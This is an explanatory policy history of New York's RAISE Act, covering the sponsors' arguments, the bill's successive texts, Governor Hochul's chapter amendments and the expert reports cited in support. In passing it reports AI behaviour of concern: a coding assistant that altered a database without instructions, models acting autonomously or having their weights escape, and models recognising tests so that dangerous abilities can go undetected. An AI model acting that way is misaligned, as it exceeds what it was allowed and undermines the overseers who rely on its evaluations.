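# The case made for New York's RAISE Act: sponsor memos, floor debate and Governor Hochul's chapter amendments

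## What is the RAISE Act, and which documents record the reasons for it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates the companies training the most powerful AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and a heavily rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, and together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text, requires them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell a state office about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also register with that office and pay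 a share of its running costs. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The act has had two texts, and the reasons given for one do not necessarily apply to the other. The legislature passed the first, the June bill, on 12 June 2025. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators would change it, and in early 2026 they replaced its entire operative article with one that follows SB 53, California's frontier AI law of September 2025. This second text is the amended act. A sponsor who explained in spring 2025 why developers should do something may have been defending a duty that the amended act no longer contains, so it matters which document a reason comes from and which version of the text it refers to.

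### The sponsors and the governor

A bill in New York's legislature usually has a sponsor in each house, the Assembly and the Senate. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, introduced the Assembly version, A6453, on 5 March 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025). Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S6953, on 27 March. The first Senate print, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), lists only his name. He eventually had sixteen co-sponsors, and BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists two of them, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, as Republicans.

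Hochul, also a Democrat, became governor on 24 August 2021, after Andrew Cuomo resigned. Ramos (2022), in *In New York State, so many bills*, counted 471 bills awaiting her review when she took office. How she handles such backlogs matters a good deal for the RAISE Act.

### Four technical terms

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that training uses. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a one followed by twenty-six zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach it.

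The amended act defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model above that line. The number is a proxy for the potential to do great harm, which legislators care about but nobody can measure before a model exists. A developer does know roughly how much computing it plans to use. The June bill added a cost test, which required the computing to cost more than $100 million. Under the version of the bill that the New York State Senate printed on 3 June, developers had to calculate that cost from average published US cloud prices at the start of training. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) predicted that the tests would cover only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

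*Distillation* means training a smaller model on a larger one, usually on the larger model's outputs. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less computing, so a law with a compute threshold could miss it. The June bill therefore covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on distillation. MultiState gave OpenAI's o3-mini as an example and noted that OpenAI had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT. The amended act has no separate clause on distillation.

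A *system card* is a report a developer publishes about a model, covering the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Companies began issuing these voluntarily. The amended act lets a developer meet its duty to report on a new model by putting the required information in its system card. The sponsors had earlier used companies' own documents to argue for the bill.

### From introduction to the vote

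Judges have their own rules about when to consult a bill's legislative history. For the historical question of why people supported the bill, each document's value depends on who wrote it, for whom, and when.

A legislator who files a bill in New York also files a sponsor memo, which sets out the bill's purpose, provisions and justification. The memo is the best evidence of the case the sponsor chose to make, but it is also advocacy. Legislators vote on the bill, not the memo, so a member can vote yes while disagreeing with every argument in the memo. In their memos for the RAISE Act, the sponsors argued for four main duties on developers, but only two were still in the bill when it came to a vote.

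The bill then goes to a committee, here the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology, where the sponsor can amend it. Each amendment produces a new print, and the bill number gains a letter. The heading of print B, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, shows that this happened twice. Each time, the committee released the bill, the sponsor amended it, and the amended bill went back to committee.

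The bill's prints show what changed and when, but little about why. Print A, dated 3 June, still required a yearly audit by an outside party and banned retaliation against employees who report dangers. MultiState found neither provision in the bill that passed, so the sponsors must have removed both in print B, six days later. The print doesn't explain that decision, so the reasons have to come from what the sponsors said elsewhere.

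Debate follows on the floor, where stenographers in each house take down what members say. For the RAISE Act, nearly everything after print B happened on a single day. On 12 June the Senate took the bill out of committee, passed it and sent it to the Assembly. The Assembly put the Senate's bill in place of Bores's identical one, passed it and returned it. (This is why the tracking page for A6453 shows no date of passage. The bill that became law carries the Senate's number.)

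The transcript has an advantage over a memo because a sponsor under questioning has to answer opponents' objections, including on points the memo left out. But it doesn't record the reasons of members who voted without speaking.

### Why a governor can bargain after passage

In New York, the text of a bill often isn't settled when both houses have voted, mainly because of a custom about when bills are delivered to the governor. She has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, or thirty if the legislature is out of session, but that period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill to her. As MultiState explained, the sponsor of a bill that passed the Senate first can ask the Senate to hold it, and by long-standing agreement it usually stays there until the governor requests it. In 2023, lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June. Hochul requested it on 22 December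 and vetoed it.

The RAISE Act was delivered to Governor Hochul 180 days after it passed the legislature, and she signed it ten days later. The long period before delivery is when negotiation takes place, but the delivery record proves only the date of delivery.

The governor also has a strong bargaining position because a veto in Albany is final in practice. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) called overrides "unheard of", even for the sixty-odd vetoed bills that had passed unanimously that year. In City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021), state senator Diane Savino said of a concession she had accepted in 2015, "Sometimes you got to swallow it." But vetoing a popular bill loses the governor goodwill and brings bad headlines, so legislators sometimes hold out. Brad Hoylman, a senator who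 later co-sponsored the RAISE Act, described the process as "a game of chicken until the very end" in the same article.

In a chapter amendment, the governor signs a bill as passed, and the legislature agrees to pass a second bill that changes it. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor, the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate the changes in private. Their agreement is informal and not legally binding, although the group knew of no case in which anyone had stopped or vetoed a promised amendment. The changes can range from trivial corrections to reversing the point of the original bill.

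MultiState estimated in June 2025 that Hochul had changed roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any predecessor. Her rate for 2025 as a whole was lower. New York Focus counted 856 bills passed, 140 vetoed, and 228 either vetoed or amended by negotiation. That leaves 88 amended, about one in ten of the bills passed, or one in eight of the 713 that City & State (2025) reported her signing. The two estimates may both be right, because New York Focus also noted that she had negotiated over more bills the year before. Either rate is high by past standards, since Cuomo agreed to fewer than forty such changes in six of his ten full years in office. These counts don't show how common rewrites as thorough as the RAISE Act's are.

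### The governor's memorandum and the second bill

When Hochul signs a bill subject to changes, she issues an approval memorandum, which the New York City Bar Association treats as a sign that chapter amendments will follow in the next session. In her memorandum for the RAISE Act, No. 76 of 2025, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that she made her signature conditional on the amendments.

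This is first-hand evidence of the objections Hochul was willing to state publicly. It is weaker evidence of her motives, because she wrote it as one party to a deal, after private talks that left no public transcript. Reinvent Albany adds that these memoranda usually describe the agreed changes in general terms and sometimes omit specifics. Press statements need the same caution. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' release of the same day, presented the signature as a victory over millions of dollars in lobbying by big technology firms. It gives little sign that the governor had found the bill too vague to leave unchanged.

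The RAISE Act's chapter amendment, the last paper in the series, opens with numbered findings in which the legislature states why it is acting. The June bill had no findings, only a short title, the new article of law and an effective date. Both houses voted on the findings and the governor signed them, so they are the only reasons in the record that everyone who made the law formally agreed to. However, people who want different things can all sign a sentence if it is general enough. The findings also came after the bargain, so they justify the text that emerged from it and cannot show why legislators voted as they did in June.

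### Timeline

Open States' *S 6953* (2025), which takes its data from the legislature's website, supplies the dates from the first amendment to delivery.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces A6453 in the Assembly |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces S6953 in the Senate |
| 3 June 2025 | Print A |
| 9 June 2025 | Print B, the text that passes |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass S6953-B |
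| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers the bill to Hochul |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it, with Approval Memorandum No. 76 |
| 6 and 8 January 2026 | Legislators introduce the amending bills, A9449 and S8828 |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs S8828 |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended act takes effect |

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Hochul's first signature came about a week after President Trump signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws. The date of her second, 27 March, comes from press and law-firm reports. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported the signing that day, and Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine give the same date. The official statute book is consistent with this date but doesn't state it. One section of the new article, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier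 developer disclosure* (2026), appears there in a revision of 3 April with its effective date.

The June bill was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the replacement eight days later. Because the original text remains the law until the governor signs the amendment, the June bill seems to have been in force for about a week before the amendment moved the effective date to 2027.

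The state prepared for that date in the autumn of 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment on 21 September. Registration for developers opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

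## What did the sponsors' memos argue, and which of their four demands reached the vote?

In the memo he filed with A6453 in March 2025, Bores asked AI labs to do four things: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The safety plan and incident disclosure requirements were still in the bill when both houses voted on 12 June. The sponsors had removed the third-party review and the employee protections three days earlier. A ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, which wasn't on the memo's list, stayed in the bill throughout.

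### The memo's argument

MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) quoted from the memo in the week Bores filed it. Bores granted that AI has "potential for unimaginable benefits", which people must manage with care. He called AI "one of the most promising and dangerous technologies humans have ever developed" and concluded that labs need to meet the four demands, "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect". He meant the bill only to reduce the chance that AI, "intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all", and thought other worries about AI deserved their own legislation.

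The argument is that AI could kill a great many people, that anyone building something so dangerous owes the public some basic precautions, and that these four are the least anyone could ask for. In the lines MultiState quoted, Bores cited no study, incident or expert to support the claim about danger, and he didn't explain why companies would neglect these precautions unless a law required them. The sponsors later cited expert reports in press releases, and Bores gave the missing explanation in an interview and an article.

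The "bare minimum" was also what remained after a round of bargaining. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview from about a month before the vote, Bores said he had started from the public criticism of SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and had accepted perhaps 95% of it. He then sent drafts to five or six major labs, asked for their red lines, revised the text and sent it round again in about December. He thought he had adopted around 90% of what industry sent back. (Both percentages are his own rough estimates.)

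Bores's unpublished draft dropped at least three parts of California's SB 1047, according to GovTech's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article. They were a new state board that would have approved updates to the rules, a public computing cluster, and a requirement that companies be able to shut a model down completely.

Bores acknowledged that the bill was narrow. In the interview he sorted concerns about AI by whether they were optimistic or pessimistic, short-term or long-term, and about one use or models in general. Most of his colleagues' bills dealt with existing harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so he aimed the RAISE Act at longer-term risks, which fewer legislators were working on. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told MIT Technology Review that this focus overlooks material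 harms such as workplace surveillance and the load data centers put on local power grids. Bores had other bills on present harms, so he and Brennan seem to have disagreed more about priorities than about facts.

The definition of critical harm sets a threshold far below human extinction, at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts with little human involvement and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that the figure of 100 deaths was part of the compromise. A rule aimed at these smaller disasters would presumably cover extinction too, but none of the four duties is specific to it.

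Gounardes sought the same things in the Senate, since the New York State Assembly lists A6453 as "same as" S6953. But his public emphasis was different. In a statement that the New York State Senate published when the bill passed, he spoke of product safety, describing a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" of the kind people would expect from any company working on a potentially dangerous product. The safety plan was the only one of the four duties he mentioned.

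### What the duties required

The text of the March Assembly bill, which the New York State Senate publishes, is much more specific than the memo's four phrases.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to put a written safety protocol into effect. The protocol had to cover the company's safeguards, testing and cybersecurity, including protection against "sophisticated actors", by which Bores meant hostile states. It also had to state its requirements in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, give the attorney general the full one on request, and review the protocol every year.

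The second duty was broader than the memo suggested. Besides reviewing the plan, a third party would audit the developer's compliance each year with the whole section of the law, including the incident reporting requirement and the deployment ban. The auditor would see unredacted documents, list any violations, assess the company's internal controls and sign the report. The developer would then have to publish the report, with redactions.

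The employee section covered contractors, corporate officers and even unpaid advisors. A company couldn't retaliate against any of them for telling management or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was breaking no law. The penalty was up to $10,000 per employee, payable to that employee. Asked how strong these protections were, Bores said "Super weak". He would have liked a much higher penalty, but $10,000 was the standard amount across New York law, and an earlier attempt to exceed it in another field had failed.

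Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill listed four kinds:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- theft, escape or unauthorized access involving the model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of the model

An incident was reportable only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked about a coding assistant that had altered a friend's database without instructions. Bores answered that a company wouldn't have to report such an incident unless it raised the risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

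In March, MultiState added a fifth item to Bores's list, "don't deploy unsafe models", and remarked that it "seems pretty important". Bores tended to present this ban as a consequence of the safety plan. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion article written while the bill awaited Hochul's signature, he wrote that companies must not release models that "their own tests find" too dangerous. MultiState gave a similar reading in its June article, in which the developer determines the risk.

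The bill was stricter than the sponsors' summary on the one duty that could have kept a model off the market. Every print of the bill banned deployment that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", whatever the developer's own tests found. A developer with reassuring test results could still have broken the rule if the attorney general persuaded a court that the risk was unreasonable.

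### The argument from incentives

In the interview, Bores argued that the bill would require little that was new, because the companies had made similar commitments during the Biden administration and were largely keeping them. He said the law was still necessary because a promise made in calm conditions may not hold up under competition. A company with quarterly results to report, two months behind in the race to build artificial general intelligence, might decide to skip a test just this once. He compared this with cigarette companies that knew their product caused cancer, and oil companies that knew theirs was changing the climate.

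His article gives a more exact version of the argument. Company A spends six months on safety testing. Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. A cuts its testing to three months in the next round, then to two, then to one. Both companies might prefer a world where everybody tests for six months, but each does better by testing for less time than its rival, however long the rival tests. This is the standard case for a legal minimum, because a company can be careful without losing customers to faster rivals if they have to be careful too.

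A penalty deters a shortcut only when p × F is greater than G, where p is the chance of getting caught, F the penalty and G the gain from the shortcut. Even if detection were certain, a $10 million fine wouldn't outweigh an early launch worth $50 million. Labenz made much the same point, noting that large companies settle nuisance lawsuits for about the maximum fine. Bores didn't rely much on the fines either. He said companies would decide about society-wide risks on other grounds, and that the bill mostly made them write down their plans, "knowing that their homework is gonna be checked". The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to stop, which might cost it far more than a fine.

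The bill set no minimum testing period and required no specific tests, because Bores thought companies understood their own systems better than regulators did. He acknowledged that this was "largely letting the companies grade their own homework", but pointed to the outside audit and the legal standard of reasonableness as limits. The audit matters a lot because, without it, companies could write just one month of testing into their plans, follow those plans exactly, and comply unless someone showed that one month was unreasonable. The law would then hold each company to its own plan but do little to stop companies from weakening their plans over time.

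The story of A and B is only an illustration, not evidence that such a race was under way. Bores wrote that companies had failed to meet voluntary commitments and that labs were already shortening their safety evaluations, but he didn't say which company had broken which commitment or how much any lab had cut its testing.

Bores relied more on New York's experience with cybersecurity. The state set security requirements for financial institutions in 2017, and in 2019 the SHIELD Act extended data security duties to any business handling New Yorkers' information. Companies must keep reasonable protections and report breaches, and the attorney general can sue those that don't. Bores argued that this approach works, since the attorney general has won cases and settlements and financial firms haven't moved to Delaware.

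The comparison is good evidence that a state can set minimum security requirements without driving an industry away. It is weaker evidence that the requirements make people safer, because settlements show that the state enforces the law but don't show that breaches have become rarer. Enforcement would also work differently for AI, because data breaches are common and each one gives the attorney general something to investigate. A catastrophe caused by AI would be rare and perhaps unprecedented, so the state would have to judge a company's precautions before anything had gone wrong.

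Bores also changed his account of how close the danger was. Before introducing the bill, he told MIT Technology Review, "We're not talking about any model that exists right now." In the podcast, he said that, as far as he could tell, no product on the market reached the critical harm threshold. In the article, written after California enacted SB 53, he described research on pathogens and a hacking tool called Hexstrike-AI and said these scenarios were "playing out today".

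The hacking example is a poor match for the bill. Hexstrike-AI was a defensive security tool, and within hours of its release people on the dark web were discussing how to use it against businesses. Except where weapons of mass destruction are involved, the bill's definition of critical harm requires the model to act with no meaningful human intervention, so attacks by criminals directing an AI tool themselves would mostly fall outside it. Bores had said in the spring that the bill didn't require companies to take cyber risk into account, and that "maybe that ship has sailed".

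Events in the autumn of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A leading lab can therefore hold a model back while competing with others, although California's law was already in force by then. In the same weeks, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

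### What changed between March and June

The table compares the March text with the New York State Senate's texts of print A and print B (the June bill).

| Provision | March 2025 | Print A, 3 June | Print B, 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on retaliation against employees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | To the attorney general | To the state's homeland security division | To both |
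| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of compute cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of compute cost | $30 million | $30 million |
| Developer's responsibility for harm done by someone else | If it made the harm substantially easier or more likely | Same | If it was a substantial factor, and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |

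The penalties changed first. In March the maximum was 5% of the total compute cost of training all the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for a later one. Print A replaced these percentages with fixed amounts of $10 million and $30 million. This doubled the maximum for a company just over the bill's $100 million line, which would have faced about $5 million and $15 million under the March version. The two methods give the same result at $200 million of spending. Above that the change favored the developer, so the companies the sponsors most wanted to restrain were the most likely to gain. A company that had spent $1 billion on compute would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one under the March version, five times the maximums in print A.

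The prints contain no explanation for the switch. The March text made developers report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year and applied the percentages to that figure. Print A dropped both the reporting requirement and the percentages. The reason might be that a fixed sum is simpler to apply, or that it spares companies from disclosing what they spend on training. Bores agreed when Labenz gave the maximum fine as $30 million in the podcast, some weeks before print A, so the sponsors had probably settled on the number by then.

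The audit and the employee section were dropped much later. The March text had only required companies to post a notice of employees' rights. The sponsors strengthened this in print A by also requiring companies to tell staff directly, within ninety days of the law taking effect and whenever someone started work, but the whole employee section was removed six days later.

Most of the smaller changes in print B also favored developers. Under the earlier prints, a developer could be responsible for harm inflicted by someone else if it had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Under print B, it could be responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Print B also limited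 compute cost to the cost of the final training run, which excluded earlier experiments and made the $100 million threshold harder to reach. The sponsors deleted a clause that let courts look past corporate structures a company had set up to avoid liability, and they specified that private citizens couldn't sue under the act.

Besides removing the auditor, the sponsors deleted a requirement that would have made an auditor's work easier. Until 9 June, a safety protocol had to be specific enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. In print B, the protocol only had to "enable" the developer or a third party to comply with the law. Developers still had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but the bill gave no outsider a right to see those records.

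### The reasons for dropping two duties

In the podcast, Bores called outside audits "really core to the bill" and whistleblower protections "extremely core", and said the protections were more or less the one part everyone agreed on. When Labenz suggested requiring only a published plan, with less enforcement, Bores replied that the text was already the compromise version. About a month later he accepted a bill that required neither the audits nor the protections.

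Bores said the employee section was dropped because his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct, MultiState reported in June. He had said in the podcast that existing law protected people who reported illegal behavior, but that the bill added protection for those who reported a catastrophic risk that "might not be explicitly illegal".

His later explanation is stronger than that exception suggests. Section 740 of the Labor Law, as amended effective 2022, protects workers who report breaches of the law or what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who warned the state that a model could help someone build a bioweapon would have a good claim under that wording, even if the company had broken no law. An engineer worried about a grave but not yet specific danger, such as a model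 whose behavior nobody can explain, would be a harder case. The deleted section, which covered an unreasonable or substantial *risk*, would have suited that case better, and it expressly protected unpaid advisors and corporate officers.

Whistleblower protections might matter most when a company uses a model only internally, because employees may be the only people who know what it can do. The bill's definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, except for testing and development. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that more of the risk was coming from such internal use, and Labenz thought whistleblowers were most likely to feel compelled to speak in that setting.

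The reason for dropping the audit is less well documented. MultiState wrote that the requirement had raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness for developers, but didn't say who had raised them or whether they persuaded the sponsors. The sponsors may have given up the audit to get the bill passed, though this is an inference.

Bores responded to concerns about cost by comparing the audit to SOC 2, a common form of outside review in which an auditor examines a company's security controls. He pointed out that every company the bill would cover already demands SOC 2 reports from its own suppliers. These companies are therefore familiar with outside audits, but the comparison doesn't show how much an audit of catastrophic risk would cost, since that field has few established methods.

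Bores said less about whether the audits would be effective. Labenz observed that the organizations able to test frontier models depend on the developers for access and are careful not to offend them. The March bill let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, and required only that the auditor follow best practices. Bores agreed that auditors could become too close to the companies, but he preferred not to legislate on the problem in advance and said he would watch how it developed.

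Five days after the vote, an expert group advising California's governor published its final report and recommended third-party audits. According to MultiState, the group called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". This resembles Bores's argument about incentives, but the report came too late to affect the June text.

### Attempts to bring back outside checks

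The agreement with Hochul restored a small part of the second duty, which was to hire an auditor every year. According to the sponsors' New York State Senate release on the signing, developers' plans must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which is a much lighter requirement.

Gounardes tried again on 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amended act. His new bill, S10373, published by the New York State Senate (2026), would make every large frontier developer engage a "third party verifier" each year. The verifier would report on four things:

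- whether the developer had followed its own frontier AI framework
- where the framework was too vague to check
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful
- whether anything the developer had told the public or the government about catastrophic risk was inconsistent with the verifier's findings

The verifier's review is narrower than the 2025 audit in one respect, since it mainly compares a company's conduct with the company's own document. But comparing public statements with the findings and pointing out vague passages are new tasks. Pointing out vague passages partly makes up for the loss of the "readily ascertain" requirement, which the sponsors deleted in print B.

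Much of the rest deals with the conflict of interest that Labenz had raised. A developer couldn't make a verifier's payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial stake in the other. Developers could otherwise choose any verifier until the end of 2028. From 1 January 2029, they would have to choose one accredited by the state office that administers the act. That office would write the accreditation rules by July 2028 and could temporarily bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with developers.

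S10373 would also give the verifier more control over what the public learns. The 2025 version would have required the developer to publish the auditor's report with redactions. Under S10373, the verifier would publish a summary within sixty days, and the developer would have to link to it. The state could get the full report on request, but the report would be exempt from disclosure under public records law. A developer that ignored these duties would risk the amended act's ordinary penalties. S10373 doesn't revive the employee protections.

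Gounardes introduced the bill as its sole sponsor, and it went first to the Committee on Internet and Technology, which had handled the RAISE Act. The bill amends a law that isn't yet in force, so even if it passed, its duties couldn't begin before 31 January 2027.

A law signed in Illinois in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The biggest developers sell their models nationwide, so many of the companies Bores had in mind will probably face a yearly audit from then even if New York never requires one.

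## Which expert reports did the sponsors cite, and what do those reports say?

In four press releases between June and December 2025, Gounardes and Bores cited two expert reports as evidence that New York needed the RAISE Act. They quoted a list of future risks from Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They also quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which warned that the opportunity to set rules might not last. The quotations are accurate, but the sponsors' framing of them is less reliable. They linked the listed risks to "near-future" AI, although the experts behind the report disagreed about whether such risks were years or decades away. They also presented the California warning as part of a "growing consensus" that the time to set rules may soon run out.

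The list of risks first appeared in Gounardes's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), alongside passages from AI companies' documents. He issued it on 12 June, after the Senate vote, so it shows how he justified the bill to the public, not what persuaded senators. The sponsors used both quotations in *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025) on 31 July, in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) on 21 August, and in the New York State Senate release on the signing.

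### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

The project began at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it (UK government, 2025). *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Mila, the research institute where Bengio works, says the United Nations climate panel's reports inspired the project. Bengio's team collected and assessed existing research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and ran no experiments of its own.

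Ninety-six experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and the writers had full control of the content, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Outside reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, so several companies that the RAISE Act was likely to cover had a chance to comment.

Three of the four releases wrongly describe the report as "led by a panel of expert advisors", and two of those add that the advisors came from 30 countries. Bengio led the report, and the panel only advised. The error makes the report sound like an agreement among governments, but according to its disclaimer, it doesn't represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even Bengio's own. Mila's notice makes a similar error by describing all 96 experts as nominees. The report also recommends no specific policies, so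 the sponsors could cite it as evidence of a problem but not as support for their solution.

### The list of risks in context

Bengio divided the dangers of AI into two groups by the strength of the evidence for them. Some harms were already well established, including scams, fake sexual images, biased output and privacy violations. Evidence for other risks was "gradually emerging" as AI became more capable. The sponsors quoted from this second group, which consists of widespread disruption to jobs, the use of AI for hacking or for biological attacks, and a loss of human control over general-purpose AI.

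The next sentence in the report says that some experts thought such risks were "decades away", while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm "within the next few years". The sponsors left out this disagreement and wrote that "near-future AI systems may result in" the listed harms. Their wording keeps the uncertainty about whether the harms will happen, but not about when.

Other parts of the report give "near-future" some support. The executive summary says each of the report's broad categories includes risks that might materialize in the next few years. Bengio also added a note about o3, an OpenAI model announced after writing ended on 5 December 2024. He took o3's test results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. A sponsor could fairly have written that some experts expected these harms soon.

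The sponsors' phrase "may result in" was, if anything, too cautious. It is closer to the wording of Bengio's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which said only that these risks "could emerge" and that researchers debated their likelihood. The January 2025 version said that evidence for them was already appearing.

Some items on the list are also more relevant to the bill than others. The RAISE Act had nothing to do with jobs, so the first item was no argument for it. Most hacking also fell outside the bill's definition of critical harm. The other two items, biological attacks and loss of control, fit that definition much better.

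Bengio reported experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. He added that making such a weapon still took substantial resources and expertise, and that the overall risk was hard to assess because much of the research was secret. He described loss of control in terms of "hypothetical future scenarios" and reported broad agreement that existing systems couldn't cause them. Some experts thought loss of control implausible in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought the probability modest but the stakes high enough to deserve attention.

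### What the latest edition says

The sponsors' December release repeated the January list unchanged, although Bengio's team had by then issued two updates. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, between Hochul's two signatures. The table compares the two editions on the four risks.

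| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Many people could lose their jobs, but many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses | No effect on total employment so far, but signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing |
| Cyberattacks | AI could do tasks of low and medium complexity, and state-sponsored groups were exploring its use | Criminals and state-linked attackers were actively using AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software |
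| Biological weapons | One company had raised its rating of the risk from its best model from low to medium | Several companies had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices |
| Loss of control | Existing systems lacked the necessary abilities | Existing systems still lacked them but were improving in relevant areas, and models more often recognized when they were in a test |

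The evidence on cyberattacks changed most, from signs of growing AI capability to documented use of AI by attackers. The last entry in the table is a problem for any law that relies on developers' own tests, because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently during it. Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

The experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI still varied widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Bengio and colleagues also called the evidence uneven. Studies of real events now provided evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, while the evidence for others came from modelling, laboratory work and theory. Their evidence stops at December 2025, so it omits a year of rapid progress.

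In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the pace of development "can create pressure to prioritise speed over risk management". This passage would have served the sponsors better than the list they quoted, because it matches Bores's argument about companies A and B and gives a reason for a law, not just for worry.

### What a synthesis can support

Bengio's report is a synthesis, meaning that its writers read the existing research and described what experts agree on, what they dispute and what nobody knows. A finding is the result of a particular investigation, which other people can check. The 77% figure is a finding. The sponsors' quotation summarizes what many findings, together with a good deal of theory, might add up to. (The findings at the start of the amended act, modelled on California's, are findings in a different sense, since a legislature can declare them without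 having studied anything.)

A report that synthesizes many studies is better than a single finding for showing that a risk deserves a legislature's attention, because any one study may turn out to be wrong. Such a report can also support duties to test, record and disclose, because it identifies what researchers don't yet know.

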